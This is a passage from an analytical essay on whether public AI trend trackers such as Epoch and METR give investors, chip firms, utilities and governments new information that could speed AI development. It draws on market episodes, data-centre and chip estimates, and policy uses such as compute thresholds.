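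Yields may also respond differently to different kinds of models. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and fell around releases of closed ones. If these effects partly offset each other, AI has changed long-term rates less than Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest.

None of these studies looks at the days when METR or Epoch publishes something. Doing so would be a much better test of whether trackers give investors new information, and it wouldn't be very hard, since the dates are public. At least one large investor does read this kind of research. PIMCO, one of the world's biggest bond managers, argues that AI could lower interest rates in the medium term, and its analysis cites as evidence Andrews and Farboodi's study, which used public data to infer what investors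 believe.

### A month-old paper and a record fall

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. According to its technical report, the final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. This was surprisingly cheap for such a good model, and anyone could read about it. On 17 January, Epoch published an article explaining how V3's design improved on earlier models. Three days later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

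Nvidia's shares fell 16.86% on 27 January. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that shares in other companies that make chips or chipmaking machines also fell, including those of Broadcom, TSMC and ASML.

Experts had noticed R1 much earlier. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) describes immediate interest among machine-learning specialists and a peak in public attention a week later, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American chart. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) dates most of the price movement to 24–27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses had circulated. According to market commentary cited in that paper,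 part of the reaction was to DeepSeek's claims about cheap training, which predated the rest of the news.

This looks a lot like the EntreMed case, in which shares jumped after a front-page story about old findings. But investors also learned some new things in January. R1 showed that V3 could be turned into a strong reasoning model, and the app's success showed that ordinary people wanted to use it. An investor who had understood the V3 paper in December might also have reasonably done nothing if she didn't expect other investors to care. By late January she could see that many people were talking about it.

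Investors reacted faster to a later Chinese model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, and Nvidia's shares fell by 4.6% between 15 and 17 July. Perhaps traders had learned to watch Chinese releases. Moonshot made no comparable claim about cheap training, which may explain why the fall was smaller. In both cases, plenty of other news could have moved the price.

A critic of trackers could reasonably cite the DeepSeek episode as evidence that professional investors overlook important public information for weeks, but it is weaker evidence that such information changes how fast AI develops. Nvidia's one-day loss was the largest by any company in stock-market history, yet it had no visible effect on the construction of AI infrastructure. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day, and the big technology companies spent far more on data centres in 2025 than in 2024.

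### A story about 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment newsletter Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an imaginary memo from June 2028 in which AI has replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is above 10% and share prices have collapsed. Citrini said this was a scenario, not a prediction. On Monday the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1%. Shares in American Express and DoorDash, which the memo describes as harmed by AI, each fell by roughly 7%, and IBM fell by 13%.

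Many journalists blamed Citrini, but there were other causes. President Trump had announced higher tariffs over the weekend. Anthropic had also just explained how Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language important to IBM's business. That probably caused most of IBM's fall. Software companies had been losing value for weeks because investors feared competition from AI agents. The falls in companies that Citrini named are better evidence of its influence than the fall in the whole index.

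The memo contained very little new data. If it moved prices, it did so by making a possibility vivid and showing investors that others were reading about it too. This makes it a plausible example of Bostrom's attention hazard, and it suggests that forecasts written as stories may affect investors more than charts do. But investors responded by selling companies that AI might harm. Some of that money may have gone to AI companies, although nobody has shown that it did.

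### The fund that bet on the trend

Leopold Aschenbrenner has turned public forecasts into investments. He worked at OpenAI until the spring of 2024, and that June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". The essay relied heavily on trends in computing power and efficiency, including trends estimated by Epoch. He then started a hedge fund of the same name, with backing from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year. The S&P 500 gained about 6% over the same period.

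If share prices had already reflected Aschenbrenner's forecasts, betting on those forecasts should have paid so well only through luck or unusual risk. Six months of one fund's results can't rule out either, and hardly anyone would be discussing the fund if it had lost money. Aschenbrenner also knew people at the leading laboratories, so his success doesn't prove that Epoch's charts alone would have been enough. Still, his essay had been free to read for half a year before that period began, and it named chips and electricity as the main things AI would need. Any investor could have made similar bets, so many probably either hadn't read the essay or didn't believe it.

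People gave him more than a billion dollars to invest, probably partly because of his essay. But a hedge fund mostly buys shares from other investors, so it helps the companies only indirectly, by raising their share prices.

### How much money could a chart move?

The sums involved are small next to what the largest companies spend. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five biggest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025. In their slides from May 2026, the figure for 2022 is $155 billion and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. Some plans have grown since then, including Amazon's, which rose to about $220 billion in July. If Aschenbrenner had put his entire $1.5 billion directly into data centres, it would have covered about 17 hours of the five firms' spending at the forecast 2026 rate.

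Most of this money comes from the companies' own businesses, such as advertising, cloud computing and online shopping, though they have begun to borrow more. Their executives can decide how to spend it without having to persuade a venture capitalist. They also seem convinced already. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending, and infer from that spending what the firms must believe. In their model, long-term economic growth averages about 7% a year, with a wide range of possible outcomes. Executives who are risking their companies on growth like this probably have little to learn from an optimistic chart. Jonathan Wachter works at Point72, a large hedge fund, so at least one big investor employs someone who can do this kind of analysis.

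Frontier laboratories need more outside capital than Amazon does, but their investors can also see revenue, which is better evidence than a benchmark. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The company was spending almost $40 billion a year on computing that quarter, at an annualised rate, so its revenue could have covered all of that spending. Anyone considering a large investment in Anthropic would look at its revenue long before looking at the ECI.

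OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion in September, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg. That is only about 4% of what the five big firms planned to spend in 2026, but it would go directly to a frontier developer. Investors who can invest that much can usually question the company's managers and study its accounts. They may also have read METR's chart, and it may help them justify the investment to their boards, but it's unlikely to be their main source of information.

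Public charts could matter more to people who lend to the industry without seeing the laboratories' accounts, such as those who buy a small cloud company's bonds. These lenders must guess how much computing power AI companies will want in five years, and a respected forecast of growing demand could make them more willing to lend. They can pay for commercial data on chip sales to check some of the forecast. A slightly lower interest rate could allow a company short of capital to build a data centre this year instead of next. This would bring frontier AI forward only if a frontier developer used the data centre and couldn't have found the capacity elsewhere.

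Start-ups probably depend the most on persuading people. Sequoia turned down the chip start-up Etched when its founders were first raising money in 2023. Three years later, Sequoia's partners were courting the same founders with what The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* calls "an all-out charm offensive". Investors can change their minds about AI hardware quickly, but Etched had also become a much more substantial company by then, so Sequoia didn't need trend data to reconsider.

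Money that goes to start-ups can still reach the frontier laboratories. Grady and Huang were writing for founders who build products on other companies' models and pay the laboratories for each use. In a hypothetical case, if a start-up raises $10 million and spends 30% of it on Claude, Anthropic receives $3 million in revenue. The charts might therefore help the laboratories by attracting investment in their customers. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and it would have to be very large to matter to a company with $65 billion in annual revenue.

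It's also unclear how much optimism causes investment. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* attributes all the growth in capital investment by American public companies since early 2024 to companies it classes as positive about AI, while investment by the others fell slightly. But a company that has decided to spend billions on AI will naturally speak well of it, so the spending may explain the optimism as much as the reverse.

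It therefore makes sense to split investors into two groups when estimating the acceleration effect. The earlier example treated them as one group, which contributed 9 days out of a possible 30. If 25 of those 30 days instead depend on large investors who can question the laboratories directly, and only 5% of a publication is new to them, they contribute 1.25 days. If the other 5 days depend on smaller investors and lenders, and half of the publication is new to them, they contribute 2.5 days, which brings the total to 3.75 days. These numbers are still invented, but the evidence on who has access and who has money makes this calculation more realistic than the earlier one. The main uncertainty is how much of the information is new to large investors, because if the share were 20%, they alone would contribute 5 days.

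## Do chip analysts and data-centre builders already have the information?

Chip designers and the companies that build data centres can buy more detailed data than Epoch publishes for free. Electric utilities and local officials probably have more to learn from Epoch's data.

### The free series and the paid one

The closest commercial rival to Epoch's data-centre series is the *Datacenter Industry Model* from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. It tracks more than 5,000 individual sites and forecasts capacity to 2032. It estimates who uses the power in each building as well as who owns the building, and splits OpenAI's and Anthropic's share between training models and running them. Every quarter, it compares the megawatts each company promised with those actually delivered.

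Epoch covers far fewer sites. It had details of 17 large campuses at the start of 2026, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), and has added more since. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres estimates that the series covered 45% of the world's working AI computing capacity by 6 November 2026 (90% interval: 30% to 78%). SemiAnalysis also has a larger staff, with over 85 people according to InfoQ, compared with Epoch AI's 21 full-time employees at the end of 2025.

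SemiAnalysis works mainly from the same kinds of public evidence as Epoch, but also files freedom-of-information requests for records of power use. Epoch relies heavily on satellite photographs of cooling equipment, because AI chips give off so much heat that most new data centres have cooling units outside, on the roof or around the walls. Epoch counts the units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and works out how much computing equipment that would support.

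At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the building implies almost exactly the same capacity. But Epoch's first estimate for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken another kind of cooler for cooling towers. Epoch thinks its estimates of computing equipment's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

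SemiAnalysis sells its models only to institutions and doesn't list a price. Collecting the evidence independently can be fairly cheap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15 to $300, monthly pictures of a four-square-kilometre site would cost between $720 and $14,400 a year. That is negligible for Microsoft but might matter to a county planning office, which would also need someone who could interpret the pictures. Epoch publishes its analysis for free, along with satellite images it has commissioned.

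Epoch and SemiAnalysis sometimes disagree less than they appear to. In early 2026, Epoch expected the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, to be the first to reach one gigawatt. SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, but it counted groups of linked Google campuses as single sites and included ordinary cloud computing. SemiAnalysis thought that only about half of the gigawatt at Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, was for AI.

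### Epoch's debt to the analysts

Epoch AI's chip-sales series depends much more on commercial research. *AI Chip Sales* says the series isn't meant as industry or financial analysis.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the series describes a different approach for each chip designer. For Nvidia, Epoch divides the company's reported revenue by estimated chip prices, with much of the price data coming from analysts and the press. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These estimates are respectable for an outsider, but the Blackwell figure is 15% too low, and Nvidia can't learn its own sales from them.

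For Huawei, Epoch mostly combines other people's estimates. The table shows each source's forecast of how many of its two main AI chips, the 910B and the more powerful 910C, Huawei would produce in 2025. Bernstein is an investment research firm. The US Commerce Department's figure may include only chips made entirely in China.

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
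| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 |
| Epoch | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

Epoch's total is close to SemiAnalysis's because Epoch trusted SemiAnalysis most on Huawei's 910C chip, so the agreement doesn't confirm either figure. Epoch calculates that Huawei's 2025 chips had the computing power of 530,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that researchers often use as a unit. With Bernstein's numbers and the same conversion rates, the answer would be about 390,000. Epoch's work gives a journalist a useful summary, including the range of opinion, but it gives SemiAnalysis only a rounded version of its own estimate.

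Epoch has also been wrong where private analysts were nearly right. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but a month later Amazon said it had 1.4 million. Morgan Stanley had forecast in February 2025 that TSMC would produce 1.1 million of them that year, and Epoch now thinks that about 300,000 were made in 2024, which brings the total to 1.4 million. The bank's forecast may have been lucky, and Epoch corrected its series and explained the mistake. But a competitor who relied on Epoch during that month would have thought Amazon had nearly twice as many of these chips as it did, and might have felt pressure to order more of its own. Competitors with access to bank research had less reason to make that mistake.

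Epoch also supplies information to industry, but there is less evidence that chip analysts depend on it. GDELT Cloud, a commercial data service, includes Epoch's free records in its paid plans and links them to its own information on companies. Its customers are paying for convenience, since they could download the same records from Epoch. Chip analysts could check their models against the code Epoch publishes, but a firm like SemiAnalysis, whose *Accelerator Industry Model* already counts shipments to more than 60 large buyers, would mostly find less detail there.

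### Can a report on bottlenecks help developers avoid them?

The critics' charge about bottlenecks applies most directly to Epoch's series on chip components. Epoch AI's *FAQ* identifies three main bottlenecks in making AI chips: advanced silicon wafers, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. All three have been scarce since 2023. The series estimates how much of each the leading chip designers used from 2024 through 2025.

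A company that couldn't get enough memory in 2024 knew about the shortage before Epoch published data on it. Epoch checks its annual totals against estimates from JP Morgan, TrendForce (a market research firm that follows chip supply) and several others. A chip designer deciding what to reserve for next year would want a forecast. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts that show whether power, buildings, memory, processors or packaging is likely to run short first.

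Epoch's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* also forecast how far electricity, chip production, training data and delays in passing information between chips would limit AI training. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips were the most likely constraints. An engineer would learn little from the report about how to build a power station or a memory chip. It is more likely to have influenced people who doubted that growth could continue, because it found no obstacle that looked insurmountable before 2030.

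Of the bottlenecks, electricity is the one on which Epoch worked most directly with industry. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry, commissioned Epoch to study AI's demand for power, and the two published *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) together. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports that they found the power needed to train a leading model had more than doubled every year for a decade and could pass 4 gigawatts by 2030. They estimated that total AI power capacity in the United States was about 5 gigawatts in 2025 and could exceed 50 by 2030, which would mean growth of nearly 60% a year.

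The report reached the people who plan power supplies. The American Public Power Association passed its findings on to utilities, RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported them to readers who follow electricity grids, and S&P Global, which sells energy data, also covered them. EPRI's own magazine, the EPRI Journal (2025), understated the trend when it wrote that training power had more than doubled "over the past decade". Doubling every year would have increased it about 1,000-fold in that time. The error suggests the trend was still unfamiliar in the industry.

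It's less clear that the report changed what anyone built. EPRI runs a project called DCFlex to help data centres use less power when the grid is under strain, which can also get them connected sooner. EPRI says the project has more than 45 participating companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and several utilities. Critics worry about this kind of effort to get round a bottleneck, but EPRI started DCFlex the year before it published the report with Epoch. The technology companies in the project already knew they were short of power.

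### What utilities know from connection requests

Developers have to ask a utility to connect a large data centre to the grid, so utilities know of many projects before Epoch could see them in satellite images. But utilities struggle to tell which projects are real. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was considering requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, compared with the state's record demand of about 85 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for over 87% of the requested power.

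Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, describe 311 gigawatts of the Texas requests as phantom demand. Developers often announce huge projects before they have customers, financing or equipment, and one 5-gigawatt campus in Texas had little more than a website with a contact button. The three write for SemiAnalysis, which sells data that would help a planner tell phantom projects from real ones.

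A national forecast is useful because it draws on a different kind of evidence. If ERCOT removed all 311 gigawatts, about 100 gigawatts of requests would remain, twice the 50 gigawatts that EPRI and Epoch thought AI might use nationwide by 2030. Some of those projects won't open until after 2030, and some aren't for AI. But a planner who knew only the requests might have considered 100 gigawatts cautious.

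Utilities have other ways to find out which projects are serious. Texas passed a law that makes applicants for large grid connections show that they control their site and pay at least $100,000 for a study, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative requests have since slowed. A utility can learn more about a particular project from a fee like this than from any forecast of AI progress. EPRI's forecasts also depend on individual sites. In 2026 it projected that data centres would use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, a range 60% higher than in its 2024 report. Energy Central attributes the increase to a surge in new sites that companies had announced or begun to build.

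### Who has the most to learn?

Of the likely readers, chip designers have the least to learn. They know their own sales, and they hear about shortages from suppliers when they negotiate for wafers and memory. They know less about their competitors, but Epoch relies most on analysts for those figures, and a company like Nvidia can easily afford to pay those analysts itself.

A hyperscaler (one of the few companies, such as Amazon or Microsoft, that run the largest cloud data centres) knows its own construction schedule but could learn something about everyone else's. This would be useful because public statements about data centres are often wrong. In June 2026 Oracle said that its campus in New Mexico would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029. They found in state and federal filings that Oracle had withdrawn its applications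 for gas turbines, and that the pipeline for the fuel cells meant to replace them faced a long review. Oracle presumably knew about its own permit problems. A rival could have learned about them from SemiAnalysis, which names hyperscalers among the buyers of its data-centre model and had sent its clients much of this research earlier in the year.

Poor public data could mislead small suppliers more easily than large companies. In spring 2026, many news outlets claimed that half of the American data-centre capacity due that year faced delay or cancellation. The figure came from Sightline Climate, which estimated that only 5 of about 12 gigawatts were under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis has an obvious interest in telling people that free numbers are unreliable. Still, Amazon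 already knows whether it has stopped building, while a small transformer maker might cut production after reading the headlines. Accurate public data on construction would help the transformer maker most, and might get some data centres finished sooner.

Permitting authorities, the local and state bodies that approve construction and pollution, initially have better information than Epoch about the projects they review. New Mexico's environment department had Oracle's turbine applications in November 2025, and documents like those are one of Epoch's main sources. But officials may know very little about projects elsewhere. TechSpot quotes Epoch's researchers as saying that xAI put the gas turbines for Colossus 2 in Mississippi, across the border from Tennessee, "possibly to obtain faster regulatory approval". A regulator in either state might have had files on only its own state's part of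 the project. Epoch's map shows both parts and is free, so even a county that couldn't justify buying SemiAnalysis's model can use it. This information could as easily lead officials to delay a project as to speed it up.

Utilities have the strongest case for needing public forecasts, mainly because they must decide so early. EPRI says that power plants and transmission lines often take many years to plan and build, while a data centre can open in a few. A utility therefore has to estimate demand before some customers have applied. EPRI made its own forecast of data-centre demand in 2024 but still commissioned Epoch to explain the AI part, which suggests that the industry lacked this knowledge. The largest utilities can also buy commercial forecasts, so small public utilities with few analysts probably gain the most.

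Whether this speeds up AI depends on how the utility responds. A utility that had underestimated demand may order a substation a year earlier, which would let some data centre open sooner, while one that had believed every request in its queue may build less. Developers who can't wait for the grid also generate their own power, as xAI did with its turbines. The earlier example's assumption that 20% of a publication would be new to chip and power firms now looks too high for chip firms and possibly too low for utilities. But a utility can speed up frontier AI only if a frontier developer is waiting for its power and has no quicker way to get it.

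## What do governments learn from public trackers, and what do they do with it?

Defenders of public trackers especially hope to help governments, because governments can regulate AI companies. In the documents that are easiest to check, officials do use the data, but mostly to study AI's economic effects or plan for its growth, and rarely to restrain it.

### Two Federal Reserve notes and an energy report

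Epoch AI's list of notable mentions in 2025 includes a note from the US Federal Reserve and a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Neither is mainly about the dangers of AI.

*The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), written for the Federal Reserve, compared the AI resources of the United States, China and other large economies. It used Epoch's database of GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together. According to that database, the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, China had 14% and the European Union had 4.8%.

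According to a note under Haag's chart, the database covers only 10–20% of the world total, so the shares are right only if Epoch finds a similar fraction of each country's clusters. If it found 10% of the clusters in China and 20% everywhere else, the true shares would be 65% for the United States and 25% for China. Haag calls the figures on Chinese capacity unreliable because China conceals much of what it builds and smugglers bring in banned chips.

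Haag still had some reason to use Epoch's data, because the Top500, an older ranking of supercomputers, relies on owners to report their machines, and China stopped doing so in 2023. He also counted data centres, servers and private investment, and the United States led China or Europe on all of them. Without Epoch's data, he would have lacked a striking number but would probably still have concluded that the United States was ahead.

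A second Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), depends more on trackers. It compiles public indicators that policymakers can use to follow AI's economic effects. Nine of its eleven charts use official statistics, central-bank data or company filings. The other two show METR's time horizons and Epoch's data on the cost of AI chips. The government has good figures on unemployment and data-centre construction, but it publishes no long-running series on what AI can do.

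Soto and his colleagues used METR's work rather cautiously. They note that a time horizon measures what is technically possible, and that fitting AI into a company's existing systems can be expensive. They also write that AI could handle a full working week of tasks "within years" at the current pace. By then METR had already estimated one model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, or about five months if the horizon doubles every four months and nine if it doubles every seven. Their caution is understandable because METR's estimates are unreliable at that length, but a policymaker who read only the note could easily have thought there was more time than METR's trend implied.

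The IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* argues that AI's electricity demand depends on how many people use it, which depends on how useful it is. The IEA therefore included charts of training compute and benchmark scores alongside its electricity figures. Epoch lists the IEA's report among those that mention its work, and Epoch probably supplied some of the data.

The IEA said it wrote the report because policymakers and markets had lacked the tools to assess what AI meant for energy. It has since begun to collect more data itself. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the IEA used satellites to track specialised AI data centres and found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes similar tracking of gas-fired power projects for data centres,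 many of which were still at an early stage. A public body with enough money can therefore do some of a tracker's work. But satellites can't show everything, and in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* the IEA asks technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

### Briefings, testimonials and the problem of proof

In 2025 Epoch AI did paid consulting for the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and for the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission. Epoch also briefed members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, as well as congressional staff and British officials.

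The two paying clients are among the world's best-informed public bodies on AI, so their decision to pay for Epoch's advice is decent evidence that Epoch is useful. But Epoch's annual review gives no details of the advice or of what the clients did with it, and they may have ignored it.

The review also prints ten testimonials, none of them from a government official. Several come from people at think tanks, who pass the information on. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center relied heavily on Epoch's cluster database for a report on Germany's AI computing strategy. He says the report informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI says all camps in Washington trust Epoch. This indirect influence is hard to trace, because an official may use a number from Epoch without knowing where it came from.

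These testimonials, like Rohin Shah's comment about DeepMind, come from a survey that was unlikely to attract complaints, and Epoch chose which answers to print. Citations are also hard to interpret, because an economist may cite a chart to illustrate a conclusion she had already reached, and the footnote would look the same if the chart had changed her mind.

A fairer test would be to brief half of a group of congressional offices, ask all of them the same questions about AI and their plans, and then brief the other half. The difference between the two halves' answers would be an estimate of the briefing's effect. Nobody seems to have tried this with trend data. It would cost little compared with most spending on influencing AI policy.

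### Did Epoch's data shape the compute thresholds?

People often credit Epoch with a more concrete influence, on the training compute thresholds in two important sets of rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*).

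Neither legal text names Epoch or explains how the number was chosen. In its review of 2025, Epoch doesn't claim credit for the thresholds either, but that means little because both date from 2023.

The circumstantial evidence is better for the European threshold. The Commission said in December 2023 that 10^25 operations would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so the Commission must have had either private information or an outside estimate. Epoch's estimate was about 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. The Commission may well have used it, but others were making estimates too.

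The American number, 10^26 operations, had appeared in public before. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and a large group of co-authors proposed it as an example of a simple threshold for regulating the most advanced models. Anderljung later told Epoch that it was among the organisations he cited most often. But his co-authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who may have had much better information about the size of future models. OpenAI had also published an analysis of compute trends in 2018, before Epoch existed. Epoch's work plausibly influenced both thresholds indirectly, but nothing in the public record proves that it changed either.

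Epoch's data are more clearly useful for judging how a threshold works after lawmakers have set it. The American threshold was ten times the European one, and if training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months. By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold, which was originally meant for a handful. The Commission can change the threshold, and it needs a count like this to decide whether it should.

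Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California used the same figure of 10^26 operations in a law on advanced AI later that year.

### What governments can find out for themselves

Kolt and colleagues argue that governments need confidential reports from AI developers to overcome an "inherent information deficit". The reports would describe models still in training, including the computing power, data and training methods used. Public trackers can estimate some of this, but usually much later. Under the proposal, only governments would receive commercially sensitive details. Other developers would receive information about risks and safety measures if they contributed their own. This would inform regulators without showing competitors how to build a better model.

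Some governments now have part of what Kolt and colleagues wanted. Several developers have promised the UK early access to their models, and the AI Security Institute tests some of them before release. In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work under voluntary agreements. The European Commission, by contrast, has had the legal power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

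California's law makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York has passed a similar law.

| Government | What it can learn directly | What public data can add |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Abilities of some models before release | Trends in chips and data centres, and models from companies that don't cooperate |
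| European Union | Documents and model access, by legal request | Signs that a developer has crossed a threshold without notifying the Commission |
| California | Safety frameworks, incident reports and some internal risk assessments | Comparisons between companies, and data on foreign developers |
| Countries with no such arrangements | Mostly what companies choose to tell them | Most of the independent evidence they have |

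Public data help the last group most. A small country is unlikely to persuade an American company to hand over an unreleased model, and may have nobody who could test it. Governments also need staff who can interpret what they receive. Kolt and colleagues call this ability a new "muscle" that governments have to develop. A government without such staff may learn more from a simple public chart than from long technical documents.

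Direct access to models also leaves gaps in what governments know. The UK institute can measure how well a model hacks into a test network but may still know little about how many chips Huawei made. The US government can use its intelligence agencies for some of these questions. Its Commerce Department estimated Huawei's 2025 chip production at about a quarter of Epoch's figure. The government would probably trust its own number when deciding on export controls, though a large disagreement with an outside estimate is a good reason to check it.

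Any government can use public trackers, including governments the publishers might not want to help. Chinese officials can read Epoch's data on American data centres as easily as a congressional aide can. But China also has satellites and can afford analysts, so Epoch probably tells its officials little about the biggest sites that they couldn't find out themselves.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposed 15 ways for governments to collect more evidence about AI risks, and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do substantially more. In early 2025, even the leading governments lacked a lot of information they could have demanded. Some of the seven have since acted.

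### How much do policymakers know?

In 2026, a campaigner who runs a think tank that briefs officials about catastrophic AI risks estimated that at least a third of the policymakers he had met in international forums had never had a serious conversation about such risks. Most of the others, in his experience, were worried about different problems, such as deepfakes. He admitted that he had an interest in the conclusion, since he was arguing for more funding for work like his. The people he meets also aren't a random sample of policymakers.

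He gave a more hopeful count for the US Congress. Forty of its 535 members had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. He said the number was doubling every five and a half months, but that rate doesn't fit the counts well. It would mean about seven doublings by mid-2026, so fewer than one member would have discussed these topics at the start. If the handful was four members, the number doubled about once a year. His doubling time might describe only the more recent growth. Members can also mention a risk in public without knowing much about it.

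Surveys would be better evidence, but few ask national policymakers what they know about AI progress. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023, and many said they felt poorly informed about AI and unprepared to make decisions about it. Local officials deal with different questions from national ones, and the survey is now old. Still, the responses suggest that the campaigner is describing a real problem.

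Senior European Commission officials also have good reason to want an independent source of numbers, because most of their meetings on AI with outsiders are with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 such meetings in 2023, of which 84 (87%) were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

Some officials are skeptical as well as uninformed. The campaigner recalls that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, officials took more interest in cyberattacks but asked him whether the rest was just hype. He told them that Anthropic was good at marketing and that the underlying trend was real. Such officials may believe an independent chart when they wouldn't believe the company. But he also thinks Mythos may have raised political awareness of cyber risks more than all the civil-society groups combined. A working product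 seems to have been more persuasive than a trend, as with GPT-3 and the other laboratories.

Some officials have heard the forecasts and reject them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said after the 2026 AI summit in Delhi that many people in global policy circles regard talk of AGI as an American attempt to dominate the discussion. Another American chart might not do much to persuade them, although Ball reportedly changed some minds in Delhi with a written report.

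### Do informed governments slow AI down?

Even officials who accept the trend may decide to build AI faster. Defenders of trackers often assume that officials who understand AI will slow it down or make it safer, and this assumption is the weakest part of the case for informing governments.

The White House is a counterexample, because it treated rapid AI progress as a reason to advance faster. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) collects data on investment, performance and adoption, and stresses that many of these measures double every few months. The Council, which advises the president on economics, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised first pulled away from the rest. It also reviews what President Trump is doing to keep America in the lead, including deregulation and building infrastructure.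 The Council largely leaves AGI, the kind of AI that worries critics most, out of its analysis, although it acknowledges that AGI could lead to explosive growth.

They may have favoured this policy before they looked at any data, since they work for a president who had already promised to win an AI race. Trend data gave them a better argument for it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had gone further in November 2024 and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A chart that compares two countries is especially easy to use in support of a policy that officials already favour. Haag's figures could reassure an American official that the lead is safe, or persuade a European one to spend more on data centres.

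Energy planning also tends to favour growth. Epoch took part in the first meeting of the British government's AI Energy Council, which works on supplying enough power for AI. Epoch's report with EPRI reached American utilities. Fox's report on German computing strategy may also have encouraged the German government to build more computing capacity.

But a government that builds more doesn't necessarily make the most capable AI arrive sooner. A data centre that Germany subsidises for its own universities and manufacturers may not affect the leading American laboratories. The effect could be considerable if the US government helps the largest developers get electricity a year earlier. The race models also suggest that governments may accept less safety testing if they believe the race is close.

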